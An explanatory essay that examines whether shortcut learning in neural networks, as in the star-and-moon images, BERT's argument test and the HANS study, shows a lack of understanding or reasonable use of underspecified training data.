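# Do shortcuts in neural networks show missing understanding or rational use of underspecified data?

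## What is a shortcut, and what do the two readings of it claim?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. It has learned a shortcut when it scores well on its developers' tests by following a rule they didn't want, and the rule stops working when circumstances change a little. The usual example is a network that recognises cows in photographs. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a rule that detects grass gets most of them right but fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), whose definition much later work builds on, adds a medical case. A network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and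 predicted pneumonia largely from how common it was at that hospital.

Some people conclude from such cases that the networks imitate statistics without understanding anything. Others reply that the training examples did not determine which rule the developers had in mind, and that grass was a good signal for "cow" in the training photographs.

### Training and testing

To train a network to classify images, developers collect images and label each one with the answer they want. The network starts with arbitrary settings and produces an answer for each image. A formula called the loss function measures how far that answer is from the label, and an optimiser adjusts the settings to shrink the gap. After many rounds, the network implements a decision rule, which assigns an output to every possible input. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points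 out that the labels give the right answer for each image but leave open how to reach it. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of what image-recognition networks pick up about the camera, explains that because the objective is only to minimise error, networks will learn a shortcut whenever it helps to do that.

A network might fit its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back at random and test the network on those. This is called an in-distribution test (often written "i.i.d.") because the held-back examples were collected from the same source and in the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as cows on beaches or X-rays from another hospital.

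A feature is any property of the input that a rule could use. The intended solution is the rule the designers wanted the system to learn, and the core feature is the property that rule uses, such as an animal's shape. A shortcut feature is only correlated with the label in the training data, such as the grass around the animal. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended solution would still work.

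When several rules fit the examples equally well, whatever leads a learner to one of them is called its inductive bias. Gordon and DesJardins quote a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who called bias any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than consistency with the examples. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture (how the units connect), the loss function and the optimiser. Geirhos and colleagues also count the training data, but keeping the data separate makes it easier to ask whether the data or the learner is responsible for a shortcut. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, both matter, because which feature a network uses depends on how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data (its predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it from the input (its availability).

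### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a dataset simple enough to inspect completely. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and contains a single white shape, either a star or a moon. The training set has 2,000 of each. Every star is in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars. A network could therefore classify the training images correctly by at least three rules, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels.

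The first network had three fully connected layers of 1,024 units, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, but only 51.0 percent on 2,000 new images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere. A rule based only on location should score about the same, because a star or moon placed at random lands in one of the "star" quarters about half the time. The score therefore gives no sign that shape influenced the answers.

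Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the same images. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position, and theirs then averaged the filter responses over the whole image. It scored 100 percent both in training and on the images with random positions. This result doesn't establish that the network found the intended solution, because counting white pixels also works when positions change. Averaging responses over an image seems a rather good way to measure how much white it contains. Geirhos and colleagues note that a test with randomised sizes would detect a counting rule, but they varied only position when they tested this network.

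In a footnote they add that a convolutional network cannot take the location shortcut "by design", which is a little too strong. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed an identical patch in the top left or bottom right of an image and tested whether a network with one convolutional layer and a single five-by-five filter could tell the two cases apart. It did so perfectly by using the effect of the image border on the filter's output. A deeper network, ResNet-18, could still locate the patch with a 128-pixel border around the scene. So convolution makes location less available to the network but does not remove it.

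### Four classes of rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each inside the one before. The first contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, and the third contains those that also pass an in-distribution test. The fourth is the intended solution, which passes out-of-distribution tests too. A shortcut belongs to the third class but not the fourth. The table shows which classes some rules for the star-and-moon task belong to; the memorising rule is an added illustration.

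| Rule | Fits the training images | Passes an in-distribution test | Passes out-of-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel | no | no | no |
| Memorise each training image | yes | no | no |
| Go by location | yes | yes | no, fails when positions vary |
| Count white pixels | yes | yes | no, fails when sizes vary |
| Go by shape | yes | yes | yes |

No in-distribution score, however high, can tell the last three rows apart. An out-of-distribution test can, but only for the cues it disturbs.

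How the test changes a cue also matters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that take spoken or written instructions and, in training, see each task together with an irrelevant visual cue. At test time, the researchers pair the instruction for one task with the cue for another. They then count how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue, which distinguishes a shortcut from poor execution of the right task. The same change would make the star-and-moon test more informative. If stars and moons swapped quarters, a pure location rule would score close to zero instead of 50 percent, while a shape rule would still score 100 percent.

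### Whose intention?

The bottom row of the table depends on which solution someone intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have firm expectations. If the designers had wanted to detect position, location would be the core feature and shape would be the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. The background is spurious if the goal is to sort birds by their own characteristics, but the bird is spurious if the goal is to sort the pictures by habitat.

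Researchers do not apply one standard when they call a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers to find out why researchers objected to a correlation. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation would not generalise, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 papers used the textbook statistical sense of "spurious", a correlation that is not causal.

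*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three existing formal definitions of a shortcut: a feature that works in-distribution and fails elsewhere, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Li, Gai and Zhang then propose their own definition and prove that, under it, any classifier that is right sometimes but not always has some shortcut feature. That definition is so broad that "shortcut" comes close to meaning "error". This report follows the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, which requires the rule to succeed in-distribution.

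Still, the intended solution sometimes follows from the task itself rather than from an observer's taste. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, studied models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the scores without changing their order cannot affect what the algorithms do, and it should not affect a sound prediction either. A model using all the usual features fell from an R² of 0.85 (where 1 is perfect prediction) to 0.23 on stretched problems. A model restricted to features that stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both stretched and unstretched problems. Someone who only ever encountered unstretched problems would still get better predictions from the model with the shortcut.

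Tanaka and colleagues also define a spurious feature in terms of probability, as one that adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none in deployment. Location in the star-and-moon images does not meet this definition, because shape already determines the label in every training image. A rule based on location and a rule based on shape therefore score equally well in training. The search-algorithm case seems different, because the extra features did raise the in-distribution score. In a *structural conflict*, the best in-distribution score requires using the shortcut feature, so the learner faces a different choice than when two rules tie.

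### Two claims that could be false

The skeptical reading holds that a system's reliance on a shortcut shows that it lacks understanding. Some definitions of a shortcut make this true automatically. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe shortcut learning as reliance on spurious correlations "rather than humanlike understanding", and on that wording no system could understand a task and still take a shortcut. The reading can be tested only if shortcuts are identified by behaviour alone, as in the table. It then claims that any system that behaves this way does not understand the task, and one system that understood the task and took the shortcut anyway would refute it. What counts as understanding is itself in dispute, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Mitchell and Krakauer also leave the matter more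 open than their definition suggests, since they ask whether "shortcuts" would still be the right word if statistical correlations ever produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

On the rational-learner reading, a good learner relies on shortcuts when the data do not single out the intended solution. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the 2020 article by three of its authors, comes close to stating this view. It argues that location and shape are both valid solutions to the star-and-moon training set, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either one. The rational-learner reading could also be refuted. It would be wrong if networks relied on shortcut features more heavily than the evidence in their data warrants, or kept using them after the data had singled out the intended solution. Checking this requires comparing networks with an ideal learner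 that weighs every feature exactly by the evidence it carries about the label.

The same magazine piece also warns readers never to credit a machine with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain its performance, which sounds much more like the skeptic. This is consistent with the remark about valid solutions, because the warning concerns what a system can do, while the remark concerns what the system's training gave it reason to do.

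### A model, a method, or networks in general

Either reading of a shortcut can be a claim about one trained model, the method that produced it (an architecture, loss function and optimiser applied to some kind of data), or neural networks in general. Much of the disagreement over shortcuts arises because people use evidence about one of these to draw conclusions about another.

Both readings can be right about the fully connected network in the star-and-moon experiment, if the skeptical reading is about the trained model and the rational-learner reading is about the learning method. The trained network does no better than chance at telling stars from moons when they can appear anywhere, and it would be odd to say that it understands the difference because it once scored 100 percent. (Accuracy doesn't measure whether the network still contains some unused information about shape.) But learning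 the location rule was not a mistake given the training data, since every image was consistent with that rule, none favoured shape over location, and only the designers preferred shape.

Neither verdict applies to neural networks in general. The convolutional network learned from the same images and did not fail when the shapes moved, so the failure came from a combination of architecture and data. Golan, Taylor and colleagues make the general point in the title of *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, which goes on to call such networks a language for expressing hypotheses. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), on the use of artificial networks to study mind and brain, applies the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between a research programme's hard core of assumptions, which its members do not normally test, and the surrounding belt of specific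 hypotheses, which they do. On this view, a model that takes a shortcut is evidence against a hypothesis in the belt, and the programme as a whole is judged by whether it keeps producing new predictions that experiments confirm.

That defence could become too easy, since it can excuse any number of failed models. A skeptic about networks in general can answer it with a failure that persists when researchers change the architecture, the data and the objective. The failure in the star-and-moon experiment doesn't qualify, because it disappeared after a single change of architecture.

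## Why would a shortcut be a sign that understanding is missing?

A program that answers questions about an argument seems to understand more than one that tells stars from moons, because it seems to have followed the argument. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied one such program, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Geirhos and colleagues and Mitchell and Krakauer both cite their result as an example of shortcut learning. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing words in a large body of text. Developers can then train it further on labelled examples of a particular task.

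### BERT and the word "not"

Each item in the test has a claim, a reason for the claim, and two candidate "warrants", which are assumptions that might connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. One warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the other is that they all do. The reason supports the claim under the first warrant and the opposite claim under the second. Niven and Kao point out that choosing correctly requires knowing at least that Google is a search engine and how redirects and consumer choice bear on monopoly, and that the item supplies none of this.

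In the best of 20 training runs, BERT chose the right warrant 77 percent of the time. People without training averaged about 80 percent and people with training about 91. All but one of the systems in an earlier competition had failed to get past 60. (The best run is flattering, since the median was 71 percent and five runs failed to learn anything.)

Niven and Kao then looked for words that predicted the right answer. The strongest cue was "not". In 66 percent of the training items, the word appeared in just one of the two warrants, and that warrant was the right one 65 percent of the time. A program that chose the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessed would score about 60 percent on the training items (0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5). It would score only about 52 percent on the test items, where the cue was less reliable. So "not" alone explains very little of BERT's test score, although short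 accounts of the experiment tend to single it out. Niven and Kao describe it as one cue among many, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot".

Niven and Kao got better evidence by hiding the claim and the reason and training BERT on the warrants alone. Without an argument there is nothing to comprehend, but the best run still scored 71 percent. Adding back only the reason raised the best score to 75, and adding back only the claim raised it to 73. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71, get 77, and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. This isn't convincing, because gains from separate experiments need not add up, and each figure comes from the luckiest run.

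Their last experiment is much stronger. For every test item, they added a mirrored copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. The copy of the Google item claims that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, so the right warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to it. A rule based only on the warrants picks the same one both times and is right exactly once, so it scores 50 percent. Someone who follows the argument switches warrants and gets both right. BERT, still trained on the original items, had a median score of 50.5 percent and a best score of 53 percent.

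Suppose BERT followed the argument on a fraction *p* of the items and used cues in the warrants on the rest, getting half of those right. Its expected score would be *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or one half plus *p*/2. Its median score then implies that it followed about 1 percent of the arguments, and its best score implies about 7 percent.

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". They also call it "a very strong learner", because on the items that were easy for it, it relied on "not" less than simpler models did. It had apparently learned when to ignore the word and use subtler cues. When they included mirrored items in the training data as well, BERT did score above chance. They attribute this to patterns that hold across claims and warrants together.

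### From a shortcut to a verdict

The skeptical argument goes from cases like this one to a conclusion about understanding. A careful version has five steps:

1. A network scores well on a test that people need understanding to pass.
2. A rule that uses only shortcut features would score about as well, and when researchers change those features, the network's score falls to what such a rule would get.
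3. The network would therefore have scored well whether or not it understood the task, so its score is no evidence that it understands.
4. A system that understood the task would have answered from its understanding, at the latest when the shortcut features stopped indicating the answer.
5. The network did not do so, and therefore it probably doesn't understand the task.

Step 3 is the *weak conclusion* that a high score is no evidence of understanding once a shortcut explains it. Step 5 is the *strong conclusion* that the shortcut is evidence of missing understanding. The strong conclusion needs the extra premise in step 4.

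An observation counts against a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a network is as likely to understand a task as not. If one in ten systems with understanding would take the shortcut, and nine in ten systems without understanding would, then seeing the shortcut should lower the estimate from 50 percent to 10. If both kinds of system would take it equally often, the estimate should stay at 50. The weak conclusion only cancels whatever the high score had added. People may confuse the two conclusions because discounting the score returns them to their starting view. Someone who already thought that a word-predicting program almost certainly understands nothing will think so again, but that confidence doesn't come from the shortcut.

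Step 4 gets some support from the way teachers judge students. If a student has memorised a solution and fails on a slight variation of the problem, the teacher concludes that the student never grasped the principle. But people who understand a subject also use quick heuristics when these work. The mirrored test also leaves "not" and the other cue words in the warrants, and BERT's settings no longer change after training, so it cannot learn during the test that the cues have stopped working. A network that could follow arguments but had learned to rely on these words would also score 50 percent.

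This objection is weaker for BERT, because its cues were poor and anything that could follow the arguments would have scored much higher than 71 percent. Training rewards whatever reduces error, so if BERT had been able to follow arguments, it should have learned to use that ability. Memorising the 1,210 training items could have removed some of the pressure to do so. The network that learned the location of stars and moons was under no such pressure, because location already gave the right answer every time. Step 4 is therefore much more believable when the shortcut was imperfect during training. For BERT, it supports a narrow form of the strong conclusion, that the trained network could not follow the arguments in this task.

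### Morgan's Canon

Animal psychologists encountered this problem long ago. In the 2026 Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading unintended signals in people's faces.

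Morgan's Canon, which the psychologist Lloyd Morgan published in 1903, forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one can fairly explain it. Geirhos and colleagues use this rule to warn against attributing a neural network's performance to high-level abilities when it can be "adequately explained by shortcut learning". They argue against assuming that a system that performs like a person must also work like one.

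The Canon supports only the weak conclusion. It gives researchers a reason to withhold credit for an ability, but doesn't establish that the ability is absent. Geirhos and colleagues add that they don't mean to imply that networks cannot acquire high-level abilities. The Canon also requires that the simpler process explain the behavior "adequately." A shortcut that explained 71 of BERT's 77 points would leave six unexplained, which is why the mirrored test was needed. Pfungst's experiment came closer to supporting a strong conclusion, because he took the horse's cue away entirely and the horse then showed no ability to do arithmetic.

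The rule is also harder to apply to large models. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that such models may encode so many subtle correlations that they could score near-perfectly on any test without humanlike understanding. Relying on so many correlations is not obviously a "lower" process than understanding. And if these correlations could explain any score, no score could be evidence of understanding, so the evidence would have to come from how the network produces its answers.

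### What the skeptics conclude

The paper *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes a framework for judging understanding, describes Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as completely dismissive of the idea that language models understand anything. It describes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis as somewhat less dismissive, since they infer a lack of understanding from telltale mistakes.

In *Deep Learning*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2018) draws both the weak and the strong conclusion about a DeepMind system that learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. According to a popular video, the system realised that the best technique was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus objects that it "doesn't really understand what a tunnel, or what a wall is". His evidence is that a successor of the system failed when researchers at the company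 Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or inserted a wall in mid-screen. He infers that crediting such systems with the concept of a wall is misleading (the weak conclusion) and that the system had learned no such concept (the strong one). The extra wall tests the concept more directly than the change in paddle height, which could upset a player's aim whatever the player knew about walls.

Marcus's later dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander shows how the strong conclusion can persist after the failures that prompted it are fixed. In *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander recalls that updates soon fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in OpenAI's GPT models. Marcus granted that correct answers had become more probable, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He attributed the gains to more data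 about how people use words. He may be right, but if failing a test lowers the probability that a system understands, passing it must raise that probability, even if only slightly.

Marcus has kept to this general view. Hoffmann's *Not on the Best Path* reports Marcus's opinion that language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns". In December 2025, he argued in Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on world models, systems meant to represent how the world works. He has been more cautious about mathematics. When OpenAI released a large set of new results in October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system could be a real step towards AGI or could fail to generalise beyond fields where software can check the answers. He argued that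 OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell, which is a version of the weak conclusion.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed Alpöge's guidance and denied that AGI had arrived. His objections concern generality and credit. Step 2 of the skeptical argument is hard to apply here, because no cue like "not" could produce a correct proof of an open problem.

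Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a different argument that does not depend on shortcuts. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, and understanding as recovering that intent from the expression. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation because it has access to only one side of it. In their example, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and then takes the place of one of them. It can manage small talk. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it cannot help her.

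Researchers were divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey in which 51 percent of 480 language researchers agreed that it could. Even if the octopus argument is right, it doesn't cover the BERT that failed the argument test, because that network had also trained on labelled examples, and Bender and Koller allow that a network "might learn some aspects of meaning" from such data. They cite Niven and Kao, along with a similar failure on a test of sentence inference called HANS, as a warning against trusting scores, and that warning requires only the weak conclusion.

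Mitchell's position has become more qualified. In 2022 she and Krakauer called the brittleness of AI systems a key indicator that they lack understanding. They said the systems lacked concepts, meaning internal models of causes, which let people generalise and reason about what would have happened otherwise. This supports step 4, since someone with a causal model of a situation has less need of surface cues. In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell still warns that systems can be right for the wrong reasons, and describes a network that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. But she concludes that whatever internal models today's systems have "are not like ours", which leaves room for understanding of another kind.

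In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell doubts that there is a single notion of real understanding, and mentions a philosopher who distinguished 25 types of it. She says a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked questions about the story, so it understands along one dimension but not another. In a 2025 review, she observes that "knowing" and "understanding" are the wrong words for libraries and most other cultural technologies. If language models belong in that category, they lack understanding whether or not they take shortcuts.

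### Three senses of "understanding"

Part of the dispute comes from using the word "understanding" for three different things. *Robust success* means answering correctly even when conditions change. *Held information* means the system contains information about the structure that makes an answer right, such as how a warrant connects a reason to a claim. *Used information* means the system uses that information to produce its answers.

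By definition, a shortcut rules out robust success, at least under the changes that expose it. If "understanding" means robust success, the strong conclusion therefore follows without step 4, but it then means only that the network fails under those changes. Geirhos and colleagues add that such networks do generalise, though in ways nobody intended. For example, some confidently label an abstract pattern "guitar".

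When a shortcut determines an answer, it is also good evidence of what information the network used for that answer. A network that picks the same warrant for a claim and for its denial is not using the connection between warrant and claim. It might still use that connection on other items, so the evidence has to come from individual items or from a test, like the mirrored one, that limits how often the network could be doing so.

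A network can contain information that plays no part in a given answer. Bender and Koller themselves list studies that found information about subject–verb agreement and sentence structure inside BERT. Those studies used probing, in which researchers test whether they can read a property from a network's internal activity. The findings concern grammar rather than argument structure, so they don't show that BERT contained the information the argument task required. They do show that its score on that task was a poor guide to what else it contained.

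The distinction helps explain the exchange between Marcus and Alexander. The failures on Marcus's lists and the repairs Alexander pointed to concern robust success, while a "cognitive model of the world" is information a system holds. To infer from either the failures or the repairs whether a system has such a model, both sides need a premise about how a system with one would behave. Bender and Koller use a third sense of understanding, a connection between words and things outside language, which a system could lack even if it succeeded robustly on every written test.

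Even robust success has become difficult to measure. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell was reminded of her earlier remark that game-playing systems could not transfer their brilliance to other domains. She replied that she doesn't know how to talk about transfer when a model has been trained on "everything". People outside a company can't say with confidence which test conditions are new if they don't know what is in the training data.

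### Old failures and new models

Marcus's 2018 paper also relied on an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test. The average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, uses the same experiment to show how skeptics overgeneralise. The best of the 2017 systems scored 81 on the original passages and 39 on the altered ones, while XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 89 and 69. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman is right about the progress, though XLNet still lost 20 points to sentences that don't fool people.

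He found the same lag in research on BERT. In a random sample of ten papers on such language models from a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The choice of model can matter a lot. On one set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 percent.

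Bowman criticizes generalizing from one trained model to networks in general. His criticism doesn't affect Niven and Kao's verdict on BERT, and he lists their paper among the results that rightly overturned earlier success stories. DeBERTa's 96 percent on the Winograd test doesn't establish that the newer model understood the sentences, either. Geirhos and colleagues report that the test allowed more shortcuts than its designers had expected, so the weak conclusion may apply to that score as well.

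He also objects to tests that consist only of items some model got wrong. A model can score zero on such a test whatever its general ability, and a careful person could too, since people disagree about many items. This objection doesn't apply to the mirrored argument test, because Niven and Kao applied one rule to every item instead of selecting the ones BERT failed.

Bowman accepts that Bender and Koller's argument is sound under some definitions of meaning, but denies that it predicts how well a model will do on tasks carried out entirely in language. Bender and Koller make a stronger claim, that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". But they also allow that if such systems ever translated as accurately as those trained on paired translations, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That makes their prediction very hard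 to test, because success on any particular task can be reinterpreted as showing that the task never required understanding.

Bowman's standard applies to recent evidence too. In a study reported in 2025 and cited in the Yale Review essay, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. For example, they mentioned that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. The finding is evidence about those models, and applying it to the systems of late 2026 would require running the test again.

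## When does training data leave the intended rule undetermined?

A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. The star-and-moon images fitted at least three, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how to construct others in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A stone is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before an arbitrary date, say 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules imply different colors for an emerald first examined in 2101.

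Goodman assumed that the two predictions aren't equally reasonable, and asked what makes the difference. An obvious answer is that "grue" is a contrived word with a date in its definition, but he replied that someone who had grown up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that people are right to rely on "green" because it has a much longer record of use in actual predictions. On that view, the difference comes from how people have used the words in the past, not from anything about the emeralds.

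The computer scientist David Wolpert gave a mathematical version of the problem in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods are equally accurate on inputs outside the training set when accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no features, which makes eight possible inputs, and a learner sees the labels of five. There are eight ways to label the other three (2 × 2 × 2), and all eight fit the training examples. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets an average of one and a half of the three right across those eight labellings. A learner that found patterns in the training examples and predicted the opposite would do just as well.

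The theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all of those labellings are as patternless as a series of coin tosses. In a world with regularities, some learners do better than others because their biases suit it. Wolpert proved that a learner can't infer anything about new inputs from examples without some bias, but not that all biases are equally good. The theorem doesn't justify a network's use of a shortcut, since it would justify any other learner equally well.

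Neither argument explains why a network learns one fitting rule and not another. For example, no network learns to classify by shape until 2100 and by location afterwards, though that rule also fits the data. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where a network could plausibly learn either of two rules. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on 200 arithmetic examples with two inputs and one answer. The first input was always two less than the answer and the second two more, so 6 and 10 gave 8. "Add two to the first number" fits every example, and so does "subtract two from the second". For a new pair such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

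The model's answers followed the first-number rule 65.3 percent of the time and the second-number rule 34.7 percent. Because these figures add up to 100, the model never used the average of the two numbers, a rule that also fits all the examples. The model's bias therefore excluded the average but did not determine which of the other two rules to use.

### Ties and conflicts

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that ties like this are common in practice. They study the whole pipeline of choosing a type of model, training it on some data and testing it in-distribution, which means on new examples drawn like the training data. A pipeline is *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors with about the same in-distribution performance. Let a predictor's risk be its average in-distribution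 loss, and let F* be the set of predictors whose risk is close to the lowest possible. If members of F* behave differently on other kinds of data, the pipeline may return a bad one even if F* contains a good one, because they perform about equally well on its only test.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model, an outbreak depends on β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 (0.2 − 0.1) and when β = 0.6 and D = 2 (0.6 − 0.5). Both settings fit the early counts, but at the peak about 15 percent of the population has the disease in the first case and about 1.5 percent in the second.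 (The peak share is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is β × D.) When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early counts, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

Underspecification differs from structural conflict, in which the best in-distribution score requires the shortcut. One example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photographs lack, so the ink could improve predictions even for a network that read the lesion itself perfectly. If so, the best predictor for those photographs has to use the ink, but in a clinic the network would have to make its diagnosis before a doctor had marked the skin. More photographs of the same kind would only add evidence that the ink is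 useful.

In an underspecified case, the intended solution would have scored as well as the one the pipeline returned. Researchers can test for this by running the same pipeline many times and changing only the random seed. If the shortcut scores better than the intended solution, every run should learn it, because all the runs optimize the same score, whereas the runs may differ if the two solutions tie.

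D'Amour and colleagues did this with BERT, the language model that failed the argument test. They pretrained it five times on the same text, then trained each of the five copies 20 times on each of two tasks. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The 100 networks trained on this task did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then had each network compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. A network that ignored gender stereotypes would rate both pairs as equally similar. The correlation between a network's preference and the actual percentage of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks.

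On the other task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A network's ordinary score gave almost no indication of how much it relied on gender, and the random numbers had a large effect on that reliance. But all 100 networks leaned in the same direction on both tasks, which randomness alone would not produce.

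In the retraining test, a spread among runs is evidence of a tie, but agreement doesn't rule one out, because a strong inductive bias could break the tie the same way every time. In the same paper's image-recognition results, for example, fifty copies of a network called ResNet-50 averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated ones. The standard deviation between copies rose from about 0.1 points to 2.4, but that is still small compared with the average loss of 56 points. Most of the failure was common to all the copies, so the spread alone can't explain it.

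### Three ways to misread a sentence

The HANS study, which Bender and Koller cited as a warning about test scores, lets us examine these explanations in detail. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". The standard training set, MNLI, contains 392,702 sentence pairs written with the help of crowd workers. Each pair is labeled by whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither.

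McCoy and colleagues suspected that networks were getting by on word overlap. They described three heuristics that a network might use:

- The *lexical overlap* heuristic answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise.
- The *subsequence* heuristic does so when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
- The *constituent* heuristic does so when that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

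Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, and all of them work well on MNLI. Among the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the label is "entailment" in 2,158 cases and something else in 261. The lexical overlap heuristic is therefore right 89 percent of the time when it applies, and the other two are right about 95 percent of the time when they apply.

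HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) contains 30,000 new pairs built from 30 sentence patterns. The heuristics give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. The table shows an example of a pair that leads to the wrong answer for each heuristic, the counts in MNLI, and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MNLI.

| Heuristic | Misleading pair | MNLI cases for and against | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
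|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

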